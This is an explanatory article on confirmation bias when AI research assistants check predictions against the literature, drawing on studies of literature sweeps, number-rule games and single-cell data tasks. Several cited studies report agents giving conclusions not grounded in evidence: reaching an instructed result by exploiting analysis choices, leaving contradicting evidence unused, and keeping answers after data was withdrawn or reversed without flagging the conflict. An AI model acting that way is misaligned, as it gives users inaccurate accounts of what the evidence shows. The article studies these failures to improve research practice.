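# Confirmation bias when AI research assistants test their own predictions against the literature

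## What happens when an AI assistant checks its own prediction

An AI research assistant is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, that can also use tools such as a search engine for academic papers. Researchers use these assistants to find and summarise earlier work. They can also ask an assistant to test an idea by writing down a prediction and checking it against published papers. The assistant does this through a literature sweep, an automated search in which it writes the queries, reads the results and reports whether the prediction held.

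Some predictions are null predictions, which state that something is absent, for example that nobody has run a particular experiment or that a drug has no effect on a particular symptom. They are easy to confirm by mistake, because a search can find nothing either when the prediction is true or when the search is poor. Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. A literature search can show this pattern even when nobody involved has a stake in the answer.

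In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day, with an average saving of almost seven hours a week. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which makes a low-effort automated check attractive. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists developing a specific research question typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

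### The steps of a literature sweep

In this invented example, a student planning an experiment on study habits asks an assistant to make a prediction and check it against the literature. The literature sweep and its numbers are also made up.

1. The assistant writes the prediction: "background music does not affect reading comprehension".
2. It composes queries, such as "background music reading comprehension" and "music no effect on reading".
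3. It reads the top results. The search engine returns 400 records and the assistant reads the first 20, most of them only as abstracts.
4. It labels each paper as supporting the prediction, contradicting it, or irrelevant.
5. It tallies the labels: 11 supporting, 3 contradicting, 6 irrelevant.
6. It gives a verdict: "confirmed".

A student who sees only the verdict cannot tell how much of it comes from the effects of music and how much from the choices made along the way. The queries determine which papers can turn up, and the cut-off at 20 leaves 380 records unopened. Reducing each paper to a one-word label discards its sample and margin of error, so the tally gives a study of 30 readers the same weight as a study of 3,000 (statisticians call this vote counting). No one decided beforehand how many contradicting papers would be enough to reject the prediction, and it was kept despite three.

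Models seldom predict the absence of an expected effect unless someone asks them to. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the research puzzles from scientists' own papers and asked for hypotheses. They counted substantive null hypotheses, in which the predicted outcome is the absence of an expected effect. Human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed a null, no model did. A null prediction in a sweep will therefore often come from the user or from an instruction that calls for one.

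### Two predictions in one sentence

The sentence about music can be read as an absence prediction or a no-effect prediction. The absence prediction is that no published study reports that background music affects reading comprehension, and one paper reporting an effect is enough to refute it. The no-effect prediction is that music doesn't change readers' comprehension. One paper rarely settles that, since any single study may be weak or a fluke, so the assistant has to weigh what it finds.

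Real experiments show that the absence prediction is false. *Emotionally congruent music and text increase immersion and appraisal*, a study of music and reading, reviews earlier experiments, several of which found worse comprehension with background music or noise than in silence. An assistant can still confirm the prediction if its queries miss those experiments. A search could easily miss *The Influence of Background Music on Learning*, for example. Its learners understood more without music, but its full title contains the terms "learning" and "working memory", so a query about "reading comprehension" might rank it low or fail to return it. Sweeps confirm false absence predictions mainly because they miss relevant papers.

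When an assistant tests a prediction of no effect, it goes wrong mainly by misreading results. Most studies report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A small study will often fail to reach significance even if music does harm comprehension. An assistant that labels such a study "no effect" is treating a lack of information as support for its prediction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) ranks this as the most dangerous error in reading clinical trials. Bao and colleagues guarded against it by adding an equivalence test wherever they claimed that an effect was absent. This test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

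*The Influence of Background Music on Learning* reports a p-value of 0.046 for its comprehension result, from an F statistic of 2.90 with 1 and 73 degrees of freedom. The ordinary p-value for that statistic is about 0.09. The reported value is half that, which matches a one-sided test, where only differences in the expected direction count. An assistant that sorts papers by whether p is below 0.05 would label the same result "supports" or "contradicts" depending on which of the two p-values it used.

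Language models have made this mistake in tests. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a summary of an imaginary trial in which one group of cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5, and asked for the most accurate description of the result. Among the patients in the trial, the first group lived longer on average, whatever the p-value. But on this question and two others, about predicting recovery and choosing a drug, the models' answers changed when the p-value crossed 0.05 or 0.10. Adding the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values to the prompt did not help and arguably made the answers worse. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better, although newer and larger models in the study did not reliably improve on older and smaller ones.

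The two predictions are also easy to confuse. An assistant that finds no paper reporting an effect has at most supported the absence prediction. If it then concludes that "music does not affect comprehension", it is making a claim about readers that its search results don't establish.

### Bias in the agent and bias in the procedure

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a widely cited review of the psychology, describes the bias as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", which excludes a lawyer's deliberately one-sided case. Some confirmation bias has a motive, as when people defend a belief they care about. But people also test hypotheses one-sidedly when they have nothing at stake, for instance by using only positive tests, which check cases where the answer should be yes if the hypothesis is true. Because the bias needs no motive, we can check a sweep for it without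 first deciding whether a language model has beliefs.

An assistant may lean towards the prediction in its instructions. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure it experimentally: a model produces text that fits the text before it, so a premise in the prompt tends to carry over into the answer, and later answers build on earlier ones. In a literature sweep, the model generates its queries and labels from text that includes the prediction.

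In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) had two AI agents analyse the same US health survey. They instructed one to find that higher vitamin D goes with less depression and the other to find no correlation. Both agents could vary defensible choices, such as which participants to include, and each reported the result it was told to find. The first estimated that depression scores fall by 0.045 points for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second agent's estimate, converted to the same scale, was a rise of 0.005 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060.

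The interval from the second analysis contains the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect an association that small, so it gave no grounds for denying one, and the two conclusions disagree far more than the estimates do. Ordering an agent to reach a given conclusion is also a cruder influence than having it check a prediction. The experiment shows how much leeway the choices in an analysis leave, but it gives little evidence of how often an assistant would use that leeway without being told to.

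A procedure can also return "confirmed" no matter who runs it. Suppose the music sweep had this rule: search for "music no effect on reading", read 20 abstracts, and confirm the prediction unless most of them contradict it. A sceptic who expects music to ruin comprehension could follow those steps honestly and reach the same verdict. A more neutral prompt or a different model may correct a runner's bias, but neither fixes the rule. One way to tell the two faults apart is to keep the steps fixed and change what the runner expects. The runner is at fault if the verdict changes, and the procedure is at fault if it still returns "confirmed" for a prediction known to be false.

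### Falsifiability and the severe test

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Both readings of the music sentence are falsifiable. But falsifiability is a property of the claim, and a falsifiable claim can pass a test that could not have shown it to be false.

Popper also spoke of severe tests, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo later made the idea more exact. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the hypothesis would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo (2018), in *Beyond Probabilism and Performance*, calls the opposite case "bad evidence, no test". This can happen even when a researcher sincerely looks for flaws in a prediction, if the method could not have found them.

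How severely a sweep tests a prediction depends on how likely it is to return the verdict "confirmed" when the prediction is false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that exactly one published study reports an effect of music, so the absence prediction is false. The sweep has a 60% chance of retrieving that study and, if it does, a 70% chance of labelling it correctly. It therefore has a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) of exposing the false prediction and a 58% chance of confirming it. A sweep that confirms a false prediction more than half the time is not a severe test, even if it reads many papers.

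Nickerson and Mayo both treat a confirmation as weak when a false prediction would probably have been confirmed too. Nickerson reaches this point through the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. If the invented sweep always confirms a true prediction and confirms a false one 58% of the time, the ratio for a confirmation is 1/0.58, or about 1.7, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 63%. Mayo's severity measures how well a method has tested a claim rather than how probable the claim is, so she would not score the result this way.

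In Mayo's example of a test that deserves trust, she weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. All three also register the extra weight when she holds three one-pound books, which shows that they detect a change when there is one. A literature search that reports no contrary papers deserves similar trust only if someone has shown that it finds such papers where they exist.

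### What registration fixes and what it leaves open

Registration, or preregistration as psychologists usually call it, means recording a prediction, and ideally how it will be tested, before looking at the evidence. In *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, Lakens (2019) says its purpose is to let others judge how capable the test was of falsifying the prediction.

Registering a prediction prevents the assistant from changing it after the fact. Suppose the music sweep turns up an experiment, like the one in the review mentioned above, in which loud, fast music reduced comprehension while soft, slow music made no difference. Without a record, the assistant could report that it had predicted no effect of soft music and that the literature agreed. Anyone who checks the record can see that the original prediction covered all background music and that the narrower one came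 later.

*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a letter on preregistration in psychology, separates registering a prediction from registering an analysis plan. A recorded prediction shows that the data did not shape the hypothesis, but showing that the data did not shape the test requires a recorded plan. If the assistant has recorded only the sentence about music before a sweep, it can still add a query when the first results are unfavorable, label a conflicting paper "irrelevant", or stop reading when the tally supports its prediction.

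The stopping point alone can considerably bias a literature search, even when the prediction is registered in advance. If each relevant paper is equally likely to support or oppose the prediction, independently of the others, a search that reads exactly 20 papers has about a 25% chance of ending with at least three more papers for the prediction than against it. A search that stops as soon as it reaches a lead of three has about a 50% chance of getting there within 20 papers.

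Statisticians disagree about what follows from this, as Mayo (2026) explains in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*. On one Bayesian view, the data provide the same evidence regardless of the stopping plan. Mayo replies that the probability of mistakenly reaching a favourable assessment still grows. That probability is the main concern for a user who sees only the verdict of a sweep.

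Registration is not strictly necessary for a severe test either. Mayo's counterexample is a search through a full DNA database for a match with a criminal's sample. The suspect's name comes from the data, but the match is still strong evidence because an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched. A near-perfect reader's search of a complete literature would be an equally strong test without registration, but an assistant that reads 20 abstracts out of 400 records falls far short of such a search.

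*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that critics can judge severity in Popper's sense without knowing what the researcher had planned, by assessing the hypothesis against the evidence and background knowledge. It grants that a well-specified preregistration can help outsiders check severity in Mayo's sense, because it exposes selection that would otherwise stay hidden. The Popperian approach works when critics have the relevant evidence. The user of a sweep has only what the assistant retrieved, so the assistant's hidden choices matter a great deal here.

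A language model may have been trained on many of the papers it later searches to test its prediction. Human researchers have a milder form of this problem. Lakens and colleagues, whom Mayo quotes, require a registration to be "demonstrably created without access to the data that will be analysed", and in a literature search the data are the published papers. Bao and colleagues left one large archive of preprints out of their study because its full text is a standard part of training collections. A timestamp can prove that the assistant wrote its prediction before the search began, but not that the prediction was independent of the papers the search then finds.

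## Choosing tests that cannot fail: the number-rule experiment

An assistant that has recorded a prediction still has to decide which evidence to look at. People often choose evidence that protects their first idea. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960 with a short game about number sequences, and AI researchers now give versions of it to language models.

### The 2-4-6 game

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students the triple 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule it followed, which was "three numbers in increasing order". Each student wrote down more triples, with a reason for each, and the experimenter said only whether each triple fitted the rule. Students announced a rule when they felt highly confident. If it was wrong, the experimenter told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

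One 19-year-old student played the game like this:

| Triples she tested | Answer | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24, 1-3-5 | all fit | start with any number and add two each time |
| 2-6-10, 1-50-99 | both fit | the middle number is the mean of the other two |
| 3-10-17, 0-3-6 | both fit | neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount |
| 12-8-4 | does not fit | add the same number each time |
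| 1-4-9 | fits | any three numbers in order of magnitude (correct) |

Her first four triples all rise by two, so they fit both her guess and the real rule, and the experimenter would have answered "yes" whichever was correct. She could have tried a hundred more such triples, grown more confident with each one, and still not learned that the rule was broader than her guess. She found out only because she announced the guess and the experimenter rejected it. Testing only examples that fit the guess has this problem whenever the true rule covers everything the guess covers and more.

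A triple such as 2-6-10 could have shown her earlier that "add two each time" was too narrow. It breaks that guess, so a "yes" means the rule allows something the guess forbids. A "no" to a triple that breaks the guess reveals much less. A "no" to 6-4-2, for example, would have been consistent with both "add two each time" and "increasing order". To eliminate a guess that is too narrow, a player needs a triple that breaks the guess but fits the rule. Her last triple, 1-4-9, did this for every equal-step rule.

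Six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one student never announced a rule. Wason compared the triples the students tested with the reasons they had written down. The mean ratio of incompatible to compatible triples was 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. The successful students also tested more triples before announcing a rule, eight on average against fewer than four. The successful group had only six people, who tested both differently and more, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two.

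### Language models play the game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven model configurations on a version of the game. Five answered directly and six used a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model appear in both groups.

Each configuration played 80 games. The starting triple always satisfied four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, the numbers in −21, −41, −91 all end in 1, are all negative and are in descending order, and the smallest comes last. On each of 45 turns, the model stated a guess at the rule and then proposed a triple. It learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, but not whether the guess was right. A game counted as solved if any guess matched the hidden rule, even if the model later dropped it.

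To measure confirmation bias, the researchers had a language model turn each guess into a small program, which they ran on the next triple. If the program rejected the triple, the test counted as disconfirming. With the plain prompt, the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every configuration mostly tested triples that fitted its guess. These ratios are not comparable with the students', because Wason also compared each written reason with all the later triples.

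Success with the plain prompt ranged from 6% of games for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Configurations that ran more disconfirming tests tended to solve more games, and the correlation was stronger among those with reasoning mode. The correlation may partly reflect general ability, since a more capable model could be better at both choosing tests and guessing rules. The pattern was less consistent within individual models: four of the six reasoning configurations had a higher ratio of disconfirming tests in the games they solved than in those they failed, but the two smaller Qwen3 models had a lower one.

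The Qwen3 models also show that success can rise for other reasons:

| Model | Games solved, reasoning off | Games solved, reasoning on | Ratio, reasoning off | Ratio, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Reasoning mode made all three models more successful, even though a smaller share of their tests were disconfirming. They may have made better guesses from the answers they received. A user therefore can't assume that an assistant with stronger reasoning also tests its predictions more rigorously.

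Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. With Think-in-Opposites, they told the player to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. For example, if the last two numbers were equal, the player would try a triple in which they differed. With Dual-Goal, they asked the player to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which did not. The player heard "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

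The researchers report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, which matches the averages for the six reasoning configurations. The five configurations without reasoning solved an average of 19% of games with the plain prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. The evidence that such prompts help is therefore good for models that reason first but mixed for models that do not. A user can similarly ask an assistant that searches papers to look for counter-evidence.

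The researchers also trained the habit into Qwen3 models so they would not need the special prompt. A "teacher" model played 1,600 games, and a "student" model learned to produce the same test turns from the plain prompt. The training data included games the teacher failed to solve, because the aim was to teach the choice of tests. The smallest model improved most when its teacher was the largest model using Think-in-Opposites. Its success rate almost tripled and its ratio more than doubled.

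Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Models trained on their own Think-in-Opposites games got better at working out which objects switch on a machine, though a direct prompt helped more. The researchers also gave them competition mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong and allowed five retries. An assistant doing a literature sweep isn't told when its first answer is wrong. The smallest model eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, up from 33% before training. The largest model's gain, from 73% to 80%, was small enough to be chance.

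More checking doesn't always improve results. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) fine-tuned a newer Qwen model on puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The model then checked its rules far more often but completed fewer new levels within the same time limits.

### When a positive test can refute a guess

Jhaveri and colleagues tested models older than today's best. It is also unclear whether their ratio measures confirmation bias, because it counts every test that fits the current guess as a sign of it. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) had already objected to that reading of Wason's game. They showed that a test chosen to fit a guess can still refute it, depending on how the guess relates to the truth.

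Suppose a player guesses "increasing by two" and the true rule is the narrower "consecutive even numbers". If the player tries 1-3-5, which fits the guess, the experimenter answers "no" and the player learns that the guess is wrong. A player who avoids such positive tests never learns this, because any triple that breaks "increasing by two" also breaks "consecutive even numbers". Wason deliberately made his rule broader than the likely guesses, so that positive tests would mislead players.

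Even in the student's game, one positive test worked. Her third announced rule, that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, allows falling sequences, so the triple 12-8-4 fits it. The answer "no" therefore refuted the rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But some are quite narrow, such as "all prime numbers". Under that rule, a model that has guessed "descending" and tests 9-8-6 is running a positive test, and the "no" it receives refutes the guess. The ratio counts that useful test as a confirming one.

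Klayman and Ha also showed that when the thing being predicted is rare, positive tests are often better at exposing errors. In an invented group of 1,000 people, ten have a disease. Ten people fit a doctor's guess about the risk factors, and six of them have the disease. If the doctor examines one of those ten, the chance of finding a healthy person, which would reveal an error in the guess, is 4 in 10. If the doctor examines one of the other 990, the chance of finding a missed patient is 4 in 990, or about 0.4%.

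Suppose the guess picks out as many cases as really exist, a share *p* of the population. A positive test is then (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to expose an error as a negative one, or 99 times in this example. The calculation doesn't apply to the 2-4-6 game, because a guess like "add two" covers far fewer triples than the rule does. Klayman and Ha conclude that "seeking disconfirmation" should mean testing the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong, whether or not they fit it.

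Their account also explains why the DAX and MED labels help people. In an earlier experiment they describe, players given these labels did better at the game while running even fewer negative tests than usual. The players treated the labels as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of each.

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, used this analysis in a test of 12 models, several of them newer than those in the number game. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", but the starting examples come from a narrower one such as "vertebrate", so first guesses tend to be too narrow. The researchers had a model classify how each guess related to the true rule. For almost every player, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, so negative tests were usually the right choice.

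Across the 12 models, those that ran a higher share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of its games, and 27% of its tests were positive. Most models without reasoning chose positive tests between 66% and 82% of the time, and none solved more than 41% of its games. Poor guesses also contributed to the losses. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed a rule about the spelling of the words at least once.

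Finding the case most likely to refute a guess is harder when all the available guesses share an error. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, asked two much more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, to discover an equation from measurements. The true curve had a narrow peak covering 7% of the range of one input, and the starting measurements all missed it. In each of 12 rounds, each model could propose equations and choose two new points to measure.

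Random choices would have landed in the peak region in 82% of trials. Sonnet 5.5 measured there in 19 of its 32 trials and solved seven trials overall, while GPT-6.1-Sol measured there in one and solved none. GPT-6.1-Sol usually measured close to the point where its best equations disagreed most, which is a standard way to choose between rival hypotheses. But those equations almost never contained a peak, so they agreed across the gap where the peak lay.

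The models could use new evidence once they had enough of it. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 found the right equation in all ten trials where it measured three or more positions inside the peak region. Neither model could run code or use a calculator, so agents with ordinary research tools may do better. An assistant could make the same mistake in a literature sweep if it compared several versions of a prediction but never searched an area that all of them overlooked.

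### Which situation a null prediction resembles

Predicting that something is absent from the literature resembles the 2-4-6 game. Suppose an assistant predicts that no published study reports an effect of background music on comprehension. This prediction can't be too broad, because it picks out no papers. If it is false, it is too narrow, and only a paper it rules out, one that reports such an effect, can refute it.

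When an assistant predicts that no paper reports an effect of music, every paper it opens is a negative test in Klayman and Ha's terms. Nearly all of these tests are useless, because a paper about bridge design, for example, wouldn't report the effect even if the prediction were false. The assistant can therefore read hundreds of papers that agree with a false prediction. To test the prediction severely, it has to go to the papers most likely to report the effect.

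A no-effect prediction is different. It covers every experiment in which someone plays background music to readers, so a positive test can go against it. The difficulty is that published experiments already have results, so an assistant can select them by outcome. It could collect studies in three ways:

- It collects experiments with background music, whatever they found. Some of them may report a change in comprehension, so the prediction can fail.
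- It collects experiments in which comprehension changed and checks whether any of them used music. The prediction can fail here too.
- It collects experiments in which comprehension did not change and checks whether they used music. The prediction cannot fail, because the assistant has excluded every counterexample in advance.

The query "music no effect on reading" from the earlier example leans towards the third approach. How far it leans depends on how closely the search engine follows the wording.

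### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

A well-chosen test helps only if the assistant acts on the result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in eight scientific domains, with tasks ranging from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown metal ions in a simulated laboratory. They ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times. For 626 runs, they analysed the trace, the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

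Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling in two passes. It first marked steps in the trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer, with a supporting quotation for each. It then linked steps where the text supported a link, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts. The researchers defined behaviours as patterns in these links and counted the traces that contained them:

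- **Evidence not taken up (68% of traces):** the agent collected a piece of evidence and never used it.
- **Untested claim (53%):** the agent stated a hypothesis and never linked it to a test.
- **Refutation-driven revision (26%):** evidence led the agent to replace its hypothesis with a new one.
- **Convergent evidence (7%):** the agent checked one hypothesis with several independent tests.

Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, so the labelling looks sound. The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused piece of evidence, so agents may still have used most of what they collected. A trace with more evidence also has more chances to contain an unused piece. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, left some evidence unused in 81% of its traces, against 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. It also revised its hypothesis after a refutation most often, in 41%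 of traces against 13%.

Agents had nothing to revise if their first hypothesis was right, so the 26% doesn't mean that they kept a refuted idea in the other 74%. A better measure is "contradiction without repair", the researchers' label for traces in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither updated it nor raised an alternative. This occurred in 23% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Those rates are lower than the headline figures but still high enough to matter for a literature sweep, where a single contradicting paper may settle the question.

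Ríos-García and colleagues also compared two standard scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and they conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix the reasoning. They did not test protocols that force an agent to update its belief after each result, so those might still help.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

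A trace shows what an agent wrote, which may differ from what determined its answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, got around this by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changed too. They used 18 questions about single-cell data, which record the activity of genes in individual cells. The agents had to choose from a fixed set of options. For each question, the researchers edited the data files in three ways:

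- **Intact:** they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which leaves the evidence as it was. The agent should give the same answer as before.
- **Withdrawn:** they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the gene in question. The agent should change its answer or report that the data can't support one.
- **Reversed:** they altered the data to favour a different option, for instance by moving a gene's activity to another cell type. The agent should switch to that option.

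The researchers confirmed with a preregistered statistic that each edit worked as intended. They called a correct answer evidence-grounded only if the agent also responded properly to both the withdrawn and the reversed data.

Agents built on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% correctly with no data. Only 41% of their answers were evidence-grounded. Intact edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation doesn't explain the gap.

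In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". Agents reported that the data could not decide the question in only 35% of the runs with withdrawn evidence, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. This was partly because the format forced them to choose. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit agents earned for the original answer fell by more than half.

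The agents' handling of the reversed data is harder to excuse. They followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so they don't appear to reflect the distrust a scientist might reasonably have of a dataset that contradicts well-established biology. Agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%).

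Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with arbitrary codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, which suggests that the agents had been relying on what they knew about the genes. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents had been able to analyse the data all along, and their prior knowledge had probably been overriding it. The codes also removed other cues in the names, so Zhang and Li treat the result as support for this explanation, not proof.

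If the papers in a literature sweep agree with what the assistant learned in training, a correct verdict is little evidence that the assistant used them. A more informative test would be to give the assistant papers that contradict what it probably learned, and check whether its verdict changes.

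## How the wording of a query decides which studies come back

An assistant can only weigh the papers its searches return. The way the search engine compares a query with a paper affects how much a query such as "music no effect on reading" distorts that selection.

### How search engines match a query to papers

Keyword search compares words. A typical engine scores a paper by how often the query's words appear in it and how rare they are across the whole collection, with no understanding of meaning, as Tay explains in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*. Suppose the assistant enters "background music no effect reading comprehension" and the collection holds three invented abstracts:

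- "Background music had no effect on reading comprehension" contains all six of the query's words.
- "Background music impaired reading comprehension" contains four of them.
- "Students understood less of the text while songs played" contains none.

The engine will probably put the first abstract at the top, although the second is just as relevant. The third also counts against the prediction, but it won't appear. If the engine requires every query word to be present, only the first comes back. Tay writes that new users often make the mistake of joining so many specific terms with AND that they get no results. An assistant testing an absence prediction could take such an empty result as confirmation.

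Embedding search compares texts by meaning. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine converts the query in the same way and returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to the query's, usually measured by cosine similarity. For a query Q and a document D, this is (Q · D) / (|Q| |D|), where Q · D is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |Q| and |D| are their lengths as vectors. A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Embedding search could find the third abstract because "songs" is close in meaning to "music".

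Embedding search can also lose the difference between an effect and no effect. A simplified engine might describe each text with two numbers, one for how much it is about music and reading and one for the direction of the finding. The query "music has no effect on reading" becomes (10, −1), and so does a paper that reports no effect. A paper that reports an effect becomes (10, 1). Its cosine similarity to the query is 99/101, or 0.98, against 1 for the other paper. The direction hardly changes the score because the topic number is so much larger. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers without clear labels, but tests of negation show a similar problem.

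### When people search for what they already believe

People tend to put their beliefs into their queries. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with almost 10,000 participants. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. That direction correlated only weakly with the person's belief (0.13 to 0.24).

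The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had picked their search term to confirm a belief, and excluding those people barely changed the result. Nickerson described this kind of bias without a motive.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase they had searched for, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations depending on the topic. The researchers then showed 251 other people identical results about caffeine but told them that the results came from different search terms. These people's beliefs did not detectably differ, so the beliefs in the first experiment seem to have changed because of the results people saw rather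 than the phrase they searched for.

Another study measured people's beliefs about caffeine before and after a search, along with the direction of their search terms. When people chose their own terms, each extra point of prior belief was associated with 0.64 extra points of belief after the search. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of that, about 7%. Giving everyone the query "caffeine health benefits and risks" lowered the figure from 0.64 to 0.55, so most of the persistence had other causes. An assistant could still do worse than these participants, because it may put the predicted answer into every query it writes.

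Leung and Urminsky also tested remedies:

- **A second search:** people who ran another search of their own did not move further from their prior beliefs, although this study had only 130 participants.
- **A warning:** some people had to consider, before searching, how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 1.67 to 0.87 points.
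- **Broader results:** a custom search engine showed some people a mix of positive and negative results on how thinking ability changes with age. They ended with a more favourable view than people who saw results for their own search terms (3.88 against 3.28), and rated the results as equally useful and relevant.

Broader results changed beliefs, but the studies don't show that the new beliefs were more accurate. They suggest choosing neutral queries before a literature search rather than relying on a reminder to stay open-minded.

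The effect also appeared with AI chatbots. People read ChatGPT-3.5's answers to one of two opposite queries. Although the answers acknowledged the other side, the groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. In a later study, two groups of people wrote their own questions to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was told to give a balanced view ended up with different beliefs from those whose chatbot was told to give the most relevant answer.

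An early AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes rewrote one-sided queries to be more neutral, for example changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did not do so consistently, and the effect persisted for caffeine. These systems are several generations old. Current research agents write many queries of their own, so how they word them may matter more than the user's phrasing.

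Wording can also affect how a model reads the papers it retrieves. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models fixed sets of clinical trial abstracts and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" A model's answers to the same positive question, asked twice, agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for its answers to a positive and a negative question. The wording had a real effect, but ordinary variation between runs caused much more disagreement. When an assistant retrieves its own papers, this effect adds to any bias in the search.

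### Why "no effect" is hard to search for

*NevIR* (2023) tested whether search models account for words such as "not". Each test item has two passages that differ only in a negation, and two queries that each match one of them. A model passes an item only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. A model that ignores negation ranks the same passage first both times and scores zero. In the original test, only one type of model did better than guessing, and only slightly.

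van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. The main types scored as follows:

| Type of model | How it compares texts | Items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional keyword search | counts shared words | 2% |
| Embedding models | turn query and passage into separate lists of numbers | 7% to 39% |
| Cross-encoders | process the query and one passage together | 25% to 65% |
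| Language models as rerankers | read several passages and put them in order | 11% to 77% |

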